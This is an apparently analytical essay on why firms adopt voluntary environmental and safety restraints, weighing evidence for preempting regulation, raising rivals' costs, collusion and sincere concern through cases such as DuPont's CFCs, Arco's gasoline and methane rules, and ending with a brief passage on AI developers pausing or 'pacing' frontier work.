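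The study measured this threat by each state's membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand residents and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. A large membership suggests that residents care about pollution and already have an organization, which lowers the organizing cost in the model. The study then compared membership with the amount of chemicals that seven manufacturing industries released per dollar of shipments. Dividing by shipments keeps a state from appearing to be a heavy polluter merely because it has many factories.

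Comparing releases with membership directly could mislead, because pollution may affect membership. People might join a group because a nearby factory pollutes, or environmentalists might choose to live in cleaner states. The study used two-stage least squares to address this. The first stage predicts each state's membership from characteristics such as education, income, population and the Republican vote in 1988. The second stage relates releases to predicted rather than actual membership. This removes the effect of pollution on membership, provided that the characteristics used only in the prediction, such as education and voting, affect releases only through membership.

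One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, or about 5 percent of the average rate of 0.357. Maxwell and colleagues call the result "highly significant", but its t-statistic of −2.06 only just passes the usual 5 percent test. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 10 percent.

Even if the estimate is right, growing membership cannot explain most of the fall in releases. The estimate implies that doubling membership in every state would have cut the average release rate by only about 11 percent. Apart from any effect of membership, the rate fell by 0.033 each year, or about 9 percent of the average. Some nationwide factor evidently reduced releases more than the differences in threat between states did.

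Another regression in the study gives more support to preemption. It measures how much each state reduced its release rate between 1987 and 1992, controlling for its starting rate. States with one more predicted member per thousand residents cut their rate by a further 0.039, about 11 percent of the average. This fits the idea that a national change in the early 1990s had more effect where citizens could use it.

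Both results rely mainly on comparisons between states, because the figures for education and voting do not change from year to year. States with more graduates and fewer Republican voters may have had newer factories or a different mix of industries. The seven industries include both electrical equipment and primary metals, so a state that made electronics could have released less per dollar than one that smelted metal, even if no firm feared regulation. The study also has six observations of each state, which are unlikely to be independent. Its standard errors correct for the wider variation among states with more industry but not for this dependence, so the evidence is probably weaker than the t-statistic suggests.

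Release rates converged over the period in every state except Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the cost of organizing still "blockaded" Montana's citizens, and point to the political power the Anaconda Copper company held there until the 1940s. This is possible, but they proposed the explanation after the exception had appeared in the data, and a few plants could determine the figure in a state with so little industry.

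### Public disclosure and the 33/50 programme

The public learned much more about factories' chemical releases during the years of the study. A 1986 law required factories to report their releases of several hundred chemicals. In June 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures, which covered 1987, in a database called the Toxic Release Inventory.

In the preemption model, disclosure makes it easier for citizens to find out who is polluting, which gives firms more reason to restrain themselves. But disclosure could also have reduced releases without the threat of a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton's finding that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out. Konar and Cohen found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors may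 have feared regulation, but they may equally have feared lawsuits or seen the releases as a sign of waste and poor management. Managers who had never added up their plant's releases could have drawn the same conclusion.

No comparable figures exist from before 1987, so nobody can check whether releases were already falling. Companies also reported their own figures, so part of the decline may reflect changes in how they estimated releases.

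In February 1991 the agency started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. It offered good publicity and some technical help, and did not penalise companies for refusing to join or missing the targets. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals in the inventory fell by 22 percent. By 1994, releases of the 17 were about a quarter lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the others.

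Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have taken the programme as a warning that federal regulation of these chemicals was more likely. The figures are consistent with this, but the chemicals the agency chose may have been easier to cut than others. Two of them, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, also damage the ozone layer, and the 1990 revision of the ozone treaty had already scheduled both for a binding phase-out. Critics also accused the agency of overstating the programme's results.

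The programme cannot explain the cuts that companies made before 1991. Disclosure is a more likely cause of those early cuts, and it affected far more than the 17 chemicals. After 1987, releases of chemicals in the inventory fell by 38 to 51 percent, depending on the class of chemical.

The state data therefore modestly support one prediction of the preemption model, that firms restrain themselves more where the threat of regulation is greater. They do not show that this restraint prevented any law. Showing that would require evidence on whether citizens demand less regulation when they see firms restraining themselves.

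### Whether voluntary programmes reduce the demand for rules

Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues address this directly, covering six environmental issues and proposed rules such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drinks. According to an account from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), they first asked people how strongly they supported such rules, and also told them about voluntary programmes that companies had adopted to deal with the problem. The researchers surveyed officials and, with help from the conservation organization Audubon, activists.

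The experiments avoid the main weakness of the state data, which is that firms in Massachusetts and Mississippi differ in many ways. The researchers varied the description of a company's programme and kept everything else the same. Hearing about a modest programme reduced demand for strict regulation among voters, activists and officials.

How many companies have to take part is less certain. Malhotra and colleagues reported in a 2017 working paper that programmes had this effect only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the version published the following year, they wrote that the effect was strongest when all of them did. Either way, a company acting alone is much less likely to preempt a rule than an industry acting together. Preemption is therefore a less convincing explanation for one company's restraint, unless the company expects others to follow or is large enough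 to account for most of the problem.

It also gives companies a reason to act through a trade association. Maxwell and colleagues cite a survey of companies that had joined or declined to join the 33/50 programme, which found that some might respond better to a programme run by their own trade association. Such a programme can also help a member resist further demands. Union Carbide, whose plant caused the Bhopal disaster, reportedly cited its participation in Responsible Care as a reason not to adopt stricter environmental practices.

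The experiments measured what people said in a survey, not what they would do in a political campaign, where opponents of the industry would attack the voluntary programme and companies would defend it. A person who becomes slightly less enthusiastic about a ban may still vote for the legislator who proposes it. The activists' responses are more informative because activists would have to do the organizing, but those a bird conservation group can reach may be easier to satisfy than those who run boycotts.

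Dana and Nadler wrote in 2019 that scholars had generally not asked whether companies' voluntary efforts change what voters want from the government, and they named this research as a notable exception.

Even a large effect would show only that preemption can work. The Stanford account gives two possible examples of it. The e-cigarette maker JUUL restricted sales of its sweet and fruity flavours, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to avoid a ban on all flavours or on all sales in shops. Stock exchanges use "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices move too sharply, which may help prevent a tax or a ban on high-frequency trading. Preemption is plausible in both cases because the industry would have wanted to avoid the stricter rule, but most companies that restrain themselves could name such a rule, whatever their reasons.

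### Arco's gasoline and California's fuel rules

Relying on research by others, Denicolò describes two companies that went beyond the existing rules and also called for stricter ones.

In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline called EC-X. California's Air Resources Board was then preparing a second phase of gasoline rules, introduced in 1992, which would make refining considerably more expensive. The industry's trade association strongly opposed the rules. Arco, which Denicolò describes as the largest firm in the industry, supported them and asked the board to base its 1996 standards on EC-X. Brown's 2005 case study, which is Denicolò's source, found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules took effect.

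Denicolò suggests that EC-X served as a signal to the board that refiners could meet a stricter standard at a reasonable cost. The split between Arco and its trade association is the strongest evidence, because an industry trying to preempt a rule has a common interest in stopping it, whereas raising rivals' costs sets one firm against the others.

It is less clear that Arco was signalling low costs. In Denicolò's model, a firm signals by using the clean technology, which reduces its sales. Developing a new fuel takes money, but it does not reduce a refiner's sales. Arco's request to the board is also weak evidence of low costs, since a refiner that stood to gain from the rule would have made the same request even if its costs were high.

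Arco's research also fits Puller's model, in which a firm invests in cleaner technology to bring about a stricter standard but has no private information to reveal. The two explanations differ on whether EC-X revealed that clean gasoline was already cheap or helped make it cheap. Denicolò recognizes that Arco's and DuPont's advantages seem to have come from early investment, but leaves that stage out of the model.

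Some evidence suggests that the rule helped large refiners. Wholesale gasoline prices in California rose relative to other regions when the large refiners began to comply, and the gap widened significantly when the small refiners had to comply too. The large refiners had already borne their own costs by then, so any further price rise would have been a gain for them. This is roughly what Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts when a rule raises small competitors' costs.

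But a special fuel can also raise prices by making it harder to bring in gasoline from elsewhere. If that gasoline does not meet California's standard, dealers cannot easily use it when local supplies run short, and all the refiners in the state gain market power. Concentration can rise without regulation too, as when Arco bought Thrifty, a sizable independent gasoline retailer, in 1997. And even if the rules did benefit Arco, it could have supported them because it feared a policy of replacing gasoline with something else and wanted to preempt it.

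The US Federal Trade Commission sued another refiner, Unocal, for unlawfully distorting the same rulemaking, in which California adopted its standards for low-emission gasoline, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce profile of the commission's former chairman. When Chevron took over Unocal in 2005, the commission made Chevron agree not to enforce Unocal's patents on such gasoline. A firm that holds a patent on the fuel the law requires can raise its competitors' costs directly by charging them royalties, so it may profit even if its own production is no cheaper than theirs. The settlement left the commission's accusation unproven, but the case suggests that better evidence of intent might include records of what a company told a regulator and what it left out.

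### DuPont's patents and the science of ozone

Denicolò's other example is DuPont. By the mid-1980s, according to Lyon and Maxwell's 2004 book, the company had broken with an alliance of CFC producers and was lobbying for tighter regulation. It held patents on CFC substitutes and gained substantial market power when the regulation came.

On this account, the rule created the market for DuPont's new products. While CFCs were cheap and legal, customers had little reason to switch to a more expensive substitute. A complete phase-out would be more valuable to the owner of a substitute than a 50 percent cut, because customers could no longer buy CFCs at all. The account also explains why DuPont took a different position from producers that had no good substitute to sell.

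The main alternative explanation for DuPont's decision to abandon CFCs is that the science changed. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not yet show a need for drastic cuts in CFC emissions. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

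The panel's report can explain why DuPont reversed itself when it did. The company's patents did not change in those three weeks, so they cannot explain the timing. The earlier lobbying is not decisive evidence that the patents motivated DuPont either, because scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont could have supported limits on CFCs because of that discovery while still thinking a phase-out unnecessary until 1988.

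But other producers could read the same report, so the science alone doesn't explain why DuPont acted before its competitors. Its patents may have let it afford to respond to evidence that its competitors had more reason to dispute. DuPont may also have expected the report to lead to a phase-out anyway, and decided to take credit for leading it. This would mean that DuPont acted when it did because of the science, but was the first to act because of its patents.

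A company that has substitutes may support regulation, but it may also have invested in them because it expected regulation. In the 1980s, demand for CFC substitutes depended largely on regulation. DuPont might have researched them to profit from a rule it would help bring about, or to protect itself against a rule it would have preferred to avoid. With either motive, it would have had the same interest in a phase-out once the substitutes existed.

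### Which companies lobby for climate rules

Two cases cannot show how common the strategy is. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, looked for a broader pattern in the lobbying over the American Clean Energy and Security Act (the Waxman-Markey bill). The bill would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but failed in the Senate.

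In Kennard's model, two firms with unequal compliance costs contribute to a politician's campaign. The politician then chooses how strict the regulation will be, and the firms enter Cournot competition. A firm supports regulation only if its cost advantage is large enough.

If this is right, industries should split over climate policy, and many did. BP supported the bill through an industry coalition, while Exxon Mobil was still denying the threat of climate change. The National Farmers Union supported the bill and the American Farm Bureau opposed it. Kennard also looked at donations from executives of the 500 largest American companies to members of the House committee that drafted the bill. Democrats on the committee supported it and Republicans opposed it. The executives of most companies gave to only one party, and in nearly every sector some companies favoured the Democrats and others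 the Republicans.

Campaign contributions are a rough measure of a company's views on climate policy, because the same committee was working on health-care reform in 2009 and executives often give to a party for personal reasons. For the main test, Kennard uses data on lobbying for the bill itself and estimates companies' likely compliance costs from their location, since reducing emissions would have been more expensive in regions that burn a lot of coal for electricity. Companies whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby in favour of the bill.

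This is better evidence than a list of companies that said they supported climate action, because it links their support to the burden on competitors. But location could also explain the support in other ways. A company whose competitors depend on coal power is more likely to be in a region that does not, where employees, customers and local politicians may favour climate policy for their own reasons.

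The Colorado electricity company Xcel Energy is an especially informative case because it changed sides. In 2004 Xcel opposed a state ballot measure that required utilities to use more renewable energy, but voters approved it. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while the rule was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants. Those plants had sold cheap electricity because their owners had already paid off the construction costs. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard. This reversal fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than it fits a sudden concern for the environment, because Xcel changed its position after learning how the rule affected its own costs.

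Another of Kennard's examples, the aluminium producer Alcoa, fits the theory less well than it first appears. Alcoa was one of the bill's most vocal supporters, while a competitor, Noranda Aluminum, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Energy accounts for about 20 percent of the cost of producing aluminium. Long-term hydroelectric contracts covered nearly 70 percent of Alcoa's smelting, while Noranda's only smelter bought electricity from a utility that generated almost all of it from coal.

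The bill would have burdened Noranda more than Alcoa. But aluminium trades at a world price, and Kennard notes that individual producers cannot influence it. At the time, the United States imported about 60 percent of the aluminium it used. If Noranda had closed its smelter, foreign producers could have replaced the metal without much change in the price. Alcoa would still have had its own additional costs and would have gained little from Noranda's closure. According to some estimates, Europe's emissions trading system reduced aluminium production there by as much as 40 percent, despite provisions meant to protect the industry from foreign competition.

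Alcoa may have had something else to gain. Kennard cites research on carbon trading schemes that gave some companies more permits than they needed, which they could sell at a profit. Alcoa also helped found the US Climate Action Partnership, the coalition BP belonged to, whose draft legislation was the model for the bill. A company that expects a climate law has good reason to help write it, even if it would prefer no law. When such a company supports the resulting bill, its motive is closer to softening a rule than to raising rivals' costs.

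Kennard's research also leaves out the first step in Denicolò's theory, which is voluntary restraint. The companies Kennard studied supported a rule without having to restrain themselves first, and Xcel did nothing voluntary. The lobbying data are evidence that some companies want rules that will burden their competitors, but not that companies adopt costly standards to get such rules.

### Why intent remains uncertain

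A firm may act early only because it expects a rule and wants to be ready. Denicolò cites two cases from Lutz and colleagues, the American appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. In both, companies did more than the existing rules required before the government tightened them. Lutz and colleagues could not tell whether the companies were trying to influence the new standards or preparing for them, since firms would adopt the clean technology before the rule whether they were preparing for it or signalling to influence it.

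Once a firm has restrained itself, its motive for supporting a rule is also hard to identify. Parella, in *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation*, argues that multinational companies may support international rules because domestic law or private standards already bind them and not their rivals. Such a company may only want to reduce its losses. In the two-firm example at the beginning, a law that burdened both firms equally restored only part of the profit the first firm had lost by adopting the standard alone, but recovering that part would be reason enough to lobby for the law. If the firm had adopted the standard out of sincere concern, or because its customers asked for it, its lobbying would look much like that of a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs.

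A failed attempt at one strategy can also look like a successful attempt at the other. Voluntary restraint meant to preempt a rule will seem to have brought it on if the government makes the rule anyway, and restraint meant to bring on a rule will seem to have preempted it if none follows. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by looking at what firms lobbied for. But they are more likely to study companies like Arco and DuPont, which got the rule and profited from it, than companies that paid for a cleaner technology and waited for a rule that never came. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often firms try either strategy or how often it works.

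A firm's profit from a rule also does not show that the firm wanted the rule. Xcel, for example, gained market share from a standard it had tried to defeat.

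## How observers can tell the two motives apart

Restraint can pay off through politics only if it changes the chance of a rule and the rule would change the firm's profit. The expected gain is

change in the chance of a rule × change in the firm's profit if the rule passes.

This product is positive if both terms are positive, as in raising rivals' costs, or if both are negative, as in preempting a rule. If one is positive and the other negative, the restraint loses the firm money through its political effects. For example, a firm may earn a premium for being safer than its competitors, and its example may persuade legislators to require the same safety of everyone. Unless such a firm misjudged the politics, it must have had some other reason for the restraint.

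Denicolò contrasts signalling with preemption theory in two ways, which correspond to the two signs. Going beyond the current standard triggers a stricter rule in the signalling model but prevents one in preemption theory. A signalling firm may also welcome the stricter rule, which a preempting firm wants to avoid. Denicolò adds in a footnote that firms in preemption models usually all have the same interests, while signalling depends on a conflict between them.

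To find the second sign, observers have to compare the firm's profit under the rule with its profit before the restraint, not its current profit. As the two-firm example showed, a firm can recover part of its loss under a law that burdens everyone equally, even if the prospect of that law gave it no reason to accept the loss.

Two positive signs do not prove that a firm wants to burden its rivals, because a rule can also replace something worse. When the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, surveyed employers in 1910, 95 percent favoured automatic compensation for workplace accidents. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, explain that injury lawsuits had been expensive and unpredictable. Employers could gain from such a law even if it cost their competitors nothing.

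The size of the gain matters as well as its sign. Suppose a standard adds 1/8 to one firm's unit cost, and a rule would add 3/8 to its rival's. The firm loses 0.049 per period while it alone follows the standard, and gains 0.030 per period once the rule is in force. If this restraint raises the chance of the rule from 20 to 60 percent, the expected gain is only 0.012 per period. The rule would have to last more than four times as long as the restraint for the strategy to be profitable, even before discounting.

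Nobody can observe how likely the rule would have been without the restraint, so observers have to rely on less direct evidence.

### What the firm asks for in public and in private

A firm that hopes to raise its rivals' costs should lobby for regulation, and a firm that hopes to preempt regulation should lobby against it or for something weaker. Firms rarely ask for stricter rules. In *Behind the Scenes of Regulation*, Shatilov (2026) studied businesses that both commented publicly on proposed American regulations and attended meetings about them at the White House office that reviews such rules. Of the comments whose position Shatilov coded, 62.6 percent asked for looser requirements and 3.1 percent for stricter ones.

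Public support is weaker evidence than private support, because a company that would prefer no rule may still publicly support one if it expects a rule anyway and wants to influence it. Vormedal and Meckling (2023) call this strategic support in *How foes become allies*. They note that a company might even propose a rule it knows will fail, to stall the political process.

Companies can also hide their support for a rule. Drahos, in *Breaking ranks*, used 71 confidential interviews and thousands of pages of internal documents to trace how American oil and gas companies responded to federal limits on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Under President Obama, a few companies were willing to back the limits in private, but none did so in public because they did not want to lose influence in their trade association, which they needed for other political fights. Some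 companies later supported the limits publicly, but one executive told Drahos that not all of them took the same position in private.

Even a company's private statements may not reveal what it wants. Some executives opposed any methane rule because they feared that supporting a modest one would lead to stricter ones. A company that could accept a proposed rule may therefore oppose it as strongly as a company that could not.

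Spending on lobbying is less informative than either kind of statement because it shows how much a company has at stake but not which side it is on. When the Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort to write a Senate climate bill, electric utilities gave him $49,000 in three months, after giving him nothing the year before. Kennard reports these figures as a sign of how much money a position on climate legislation attracts, but the utilities could have been paying either to promote the bill or to weaken it.

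### Who would bear the cost

Observers can estimate what each company would pay under a proposal that a firm supports, then check whether rivals' costs would exceed the firm's own by enough to raise its profit. A proposal that exempts the competitors best able to expand probably fails this test, however strict it looks. A firm that only wants to soften a rule it cannot stop will support requirements that most of the industry already meets.

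A company that lobbies for a threshold just above or below its own position may reveal more about its interests than one that endorses a bill in general terms, because a threshold can greatly affect what a company gains or loses. The Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009 would have given free emission permits to trade-exposed manufacturing industries whose energy costs exceeded 5 percent of their output. In *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records*, Meng (2013) found that companies expecting these permits gained value relative to companies below the threshold.

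An unequal burden does not prove intent, because the dirtiest or most dangerous firms may have to pay the most under any effective rule. Some oil executives accused the largest companies of supporting methane limits as a way of "culling the herd". The companies Drahos interviewed denied this and said that leaks anywhere were damaging the reputation of all natural gas. Drahos acknowledges that they may have been unwilling to admit a competitive motive, but concern for the industry's reputation is also a plausible motive.

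One way to tell these motives apart is by how a firm responds to proposals that would make compliance cheaper for its rivals, such as free technology, subsidised equipment or technical advice. A firm worried about the industry's reputation, or about the harm itself, should welcome them, while one trying to raise its rivals' costs should resist them because its profit depends on compliance being expensive for others.

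### Whether it acts alone, and when

A firm trying to preempt regulation usually has to recruit its competitors, because one company's restraint rarely satisfies the public, as the survey experiments suggest. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs gains little from a voluntary agreement, because the rivals that the standard would hurt have no reason to sign. It may still invite them, so that it can cite their refusal as evidence that a law is needed. Acting alone is therefore some evidence against preemption, but weaker evidence if the firm causes most of the problem or expects others to follow.

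Observers can also consider when a firm adopts the standard. Preemption makes sense only when the government is threatening to impose a rule, while a firm has reason to signal when the government is disinclined to act but could change its mind.

The methane limits allow an unusual comparison because three American administrations successively adopted, repealed and restored the same rule. While the first Trump administration was trying to repeal it, 12 companies, beginning with ExxonMobil, publicly supported federal regulation. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest trade association, also announced its support in 2021, when the Biden administration was almost certain to restore the rule. Drahos attributes this partly to the association's wish to gain "a seat at the table". The 12 companies had no such incentive, and an internal Shell email suggests that opposing the repeal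 had strained the company's relations with the Trump administration. Their support is therefore better evidence of wanting a rule than the association's.

Oil and gas companies' support for a rule on leaks does not show why they wanted one. Some executives feared that investors would leave an industry that ignored its leaks. By August 2019, investors with more than $5.5 trillion in assets had asked oil and gas companies to support continued regulation. Another executive's company expected harsher rules if the industry's record did not improve. It supported a moderate rule partly to preempt a stricter one, even though the government at the time was not threatening to impose one. Companies that plan decades ahead may try to preempt rules that no legislature is yet considering.

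A change of government also helps test how durable a company's support is. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to turn back into opposition quickly once the political climate changes.

### Whether it calls the restraint cheap or burdensome

A firm that wants a rule will cite its own restraint as proof that the rule is workable, so it should present compliance as cheap. A firm trying to preempt a rule will cite its restraint as proof that the rule is unnecessary, and has reason to emphasise how much it has already given up and how expensive further steps would be. It also has to avoid looking like a low-cost firm, because regulators may treat such firms more strictly if the rule passes anyway, as the Erb Institute explains.

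Firms can easily make claims about cost, so this test is more useful when a firm describes the same measure to different audiences. A company that tells legislators its restraint is a great sacrifice but tells investors it will barely affect earnings is probably not trying to signal low costs. If it instead publishes its costs and lets outsiders check them, it gives the government evidence that would help justify a rule.

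A firm's claim that its standard is affordable does little to separate sincere concern from an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because a firm with either motive wants others to adopt the standard and so has reason to say they can afford it. Sharing the technology for meeting the standard is better evidence of sincere concern, because a firm that gives it away loses the cost advantage it would have profited from.

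Observers can also look at who is able to see the restraint, because Denicolò points out that a signalling firm needs only the government to notice it. If a firm makes a costly change to an industrial process and documents it in detail for a regulator but barely mentions it in advertising, customer demand does not easily explain the change.

### How rivals and their share prices react

If a rule would raise rivals' costs, the rivals should oppose it. When the rule becomes more likely, their shares should fall and those of the firm that restrained itself should rise. If that firm is instead trying to preempt a rule that would hurt the whole industry, every firm's shares should fall when the rule becomes more likely.

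Economists often look for such effects with an event study, which measures how far a company's share price moves on the day of news, beyond what the market's overall movement explains. It is hard to know when investors learned the news. If they already thought a rule had a 70 percent chance of passing, its passage moves prices by only 30 percent of its full effect.

Meng used a prediction market. From May 2009 to the end of 2010, people could bet on the Intrade exchange on whether the United States would enact a cap-and-trade system for emissions. Meng treated the price of a bet as a rough daily estimate of the probability and compared its movements with those of share prices. If a company's shares rise by an extra 0.5 percent whenever the chance of a law rises by 10 percentage points, the law would be worth about 5 percent of the company's value. Meng estimated that the bill would have cost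 listed American companies $150 billion in total.

Later research used the same method to sort the companies that lobbied on the bill into expected winners and losers. According to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, the losers lobbied more effectively, and lobbying overall reduced the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points. If this is typical, many attempts to raise rivals' costs will fail, so observers should not take the absence of a rule as a sign that a firm was trying to prevent one.

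Rivals' share prices can also react when a firm announces its restraint. A fall is more informative than a rise because it suggests that investors expect a rule to follow and to hurt the rivals, whereas a rise is weak evidence, since rivals gain customers whatever the firm's motive.

Even careful studies of share prices can disagree. Maloney and McCormick's 1982 results suggested that American limits on cotton dust in textile mills gave larger firms an advantage. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found no such advantage. They found that no single event significantly affected share prices, and their best overall estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. Share-price studies are also of little use when the main rivals are private companies or small divisions of large ones.

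### Whether the restraint outlasts the politics

If the prospect of a rule disappears, a firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs has no reason to keep its restraint. A preempting firm needs to keep its restraint only as long as the threat could return. If the rule passes, the preempting firm can cut back to the legal minimum wherever it had gone further. A firm that keeps a costly restraint long after the political benefits have ended probably had another reason for adopting it.

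This is one of the better tests for sincere concern, but its result often comes too late to help a legislator. It also fails if the firm cannot reverse the restraint, or if dropping it would cause a scandal.

### What collusion and sincere concern predict

Competitors can also profit without government help by agreeing to produce less, but such agreements are fragile. If the two firms in the simple Cournot market share a monopolist's output, each earns 0.125. If one breaks the agreement and produces the amount that maximizes its own profit, it earns 0.141 and the other earns 0.094. Colluding firms therefore need to watch each other, and each will limit its output only if the others do. They may also welcome a law that limits output, because the government would then enforce the agreement for them.

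An agreement that caps how much each competitor may do to reduce a harm can be a sign of collusion. Competitors set such a cap to avoid an expensive contest over quality. If they wanted to reduce the harm, or to persuade the public that they had, they would agree on a minimum instead. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) describes such a cap. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit the use of technology they already had for cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal requirement.

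The Clean Truck Partnership is harder to interpret. In 2023, four manufacturers with up to 99 percent of the American heavy-truck market agreed to follow California's rules on truck sales and emissions. The FTC, the federal antitrust agency, objected that the agreement's limits on output would continue even if the rules became invalid. Such persistence would suggest sincerity in a single firm, but when firms together control a market, it may suggest that following the rules was never their aim. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, acknowledged that some decisions of this kind might have been well-intentioned, but he doubted it.

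Columbia Law School's *The FTC Asserts (and Oversteps) its Antitrust Authority* argued in response that the commission had played down California's central role. If a regulator proposed the terms, the agreement looks more like a bargain made under the threat of regulation than like a cartel. The commission closed its investigation in August 2025, after the manufacturers promised to act independently and make no similar agreements, so no court decided which account was right.

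A firm that is sincerely concerned about harm should care more about how much harm a rule prevents than about who pays for it. The best evidence comes from choices in which preventing harm conflicts with burdening rivals. Suppose a legislature is considering two bills, one that would prevent 80 percent of the harm and burden all firms equally, and one that would prevent 50 percent and fall mainly on the firm's rivals. A sincere firm should prefer the first, and a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs should prefer the second. A firm trying to preempt regulation would rather have neither.

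The table sets out what each motive would usually lead a firm to do or investors to expect.

| | Raising rivals' costs | Preempting a rule | Collusion | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lobbying | For a stricter rule | Against the rule, or for a weaker one | For a rule only if it limits output | For rules the firm thinks effective |
| Cheaper compliance for rivals | Resists it | Supports it | Indifferent, unless it increases output | Supports it |
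| Participation | Acts alone | Recruits the industry | Recruits the main competitors | Acts alone if necessary |
| Timing | Government is undecided | A rule threatens | Competition is hurting profits | Evidence of harm appears |
| Description of the cost | Cheap | Burdensome | Whatever justifies higher prices | Affordable for others too |
| Rivals' shares at the announcement | Fall | Rise | Rise | Rise slightly |
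| Once a rule is out of the question | Drops the restraint | Drops it gradually | Keeps it if competitors do | Keeps it |

A firm's private lobbying helps observers tell preemption from raising rivals' costs, but it is poor evidence for telling raising rivals' costs from sincere concern. Better evidence for the latter is whether the firm supports making compliance cheaper for its rivals, and whether it keeps its own restraint once a rule is out of the question. The second test can mislead, because a sincere firm may give up a restraint that is driving it out of business.

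### How much one observation should change an observer's mind

An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a single piece of evidence should change the probability of each motive. The observer multiplies each motive's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that motive were the true one, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The government in Denicolò's model uses the same rule to revise its estimate of costs.

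The following example uses invented starting probabilities and likelihoods, and assumes that the four motives are the only possible ones. The observer learns either that the firm has publicly called for a stricter rule or that it has asked for one in a private meeting.

| | Starting probability | Likelihood of a public call | Probability after a public call | Likelihood of a private request | Probability after a private request |
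|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preempting a rule | 50% | 40% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| Raising rivals' costs | 20% | 80% | 30% | 60% | 46% |
| Sincere concern | 25% | 60% | 28% | 45% | 43% |
| Collusion | 5% | 40% | 4% | 10% | 2% |

The public call barely changes the probability of each motive, because a preempting firm might well make such a call to influence a rule it expects anyway. Preemption remains the most likely motive. The private request reduces the probability of preemption from 50 to 10 percent, but leaves raising rivals' costs and sincere concern almost equally likely.

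Suppose the observer then learns that the firm has offered its technology to competitors for free. If a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs has a 5 percent chance of making such an offer, a sincere firm 40 percent, a firm preempting regulation 30 percent, and a colluding firm 20 percent, the probability of sincere concern rises to 76 percent and that of raising rivals' costs falls to 10 percent.

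Observers should judge a firm's behaviour by how likely it is under each motive, not by how unusual it is. Shatilov's figure of 3.1 percent shows that businesses seldom ask for stricter rules, but both a sincere firm and one seeking an advantage over its rivals might do so. Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. A press release adds almost no evidence if the firm's lobbyists adapted it from their own private letter.

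### Cases the tests handle badly

The best evidence of a firm's motive comes from before the outcome, because a stricter rule that follows a firm's restraint could be one the firm wanted or one it failed to prevent. As a bill advances, a firm trying to preempt it is likely to offer more restraint if lawmakers drop it, while a firm that wants the bill is likely to help its sponsors answer objections.

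A firm's statements are much less useful after the rule has passed. Hacker and Pierson list several reasons why businesses come to accept laws they once fought. A business may see no chance of repeal, may have succeeded in softening the law, or may have changed its mind. The firms hurt most by the law may also have closed, leaving only those that can operate under it.

A firm's motives can also be mixed. In Drahos's account, a company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule improves the industry's reputation enough. Observers can then estimate how much of the cost each motive could explain. In the earlier example, if the rule lasted only as long as the restraint, the expected political gain would cover about a quarter of what the firm gave up. Something else would have to explain the rest, although the political gain might still have been decisive.

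People within a firm may disagree, so a single email or speech may reveal only one person's motive. The firm's position can also change with its leaders. According to Kennard, Exxon Mobil denied the threat of climate change until new leadership grudgingly acknowledged it in 2014. The most relevant evidence is usually what the people who approved the cost knew and discussed at the time. If a company's safety staff proposed the restraint for one reason and its board approved it for another, the board's reason better predicts whether the restraint will last.

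Finally, a firm may support a law in one legislature to preempt rules in another. Suppose two states are each considering a rule that would cost a firm 20, and each rule has a 60 percent chance of passing. The firm expects to pay 24. It would gain 9 from a national law that cost it 15 and barred the states from making their own rules. If the national law left the states free to act, it could cost the firm up to 15 more than having no national law. So the firm's support for the national law would depend entirely on the preemption clause, and observers could test this by asking whether the firm would support the same law without it.

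A firm may also support a national law for reasons other than avoiding stricter state rules. Dominion Energy, which ran interstate pipelines, supported federal methane limits partly because differing state rules made compliance difficult. In the 1980s, German carmakers that had to fit catalytic converters at home lobbied for similar requirements across Europe. Vormedal and Meckling explain this as an attempt to impose the same costs on foreign competitors. The German rule already bound the carmakers, so they had nothing left to preempt at home.

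## What an AI developer would gain or lose by pausing

In most of the economic models above, a firm that restrains itself pays a little more for each unit it sells. An AI developer that pauses mainly loses time. Its existing models cost no more to run, but its next model comes out later, and customers may leave if a competitor releases a better one first. In 2026 the industry began to speak of "pacing", which means slowing down without stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have. Its author, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

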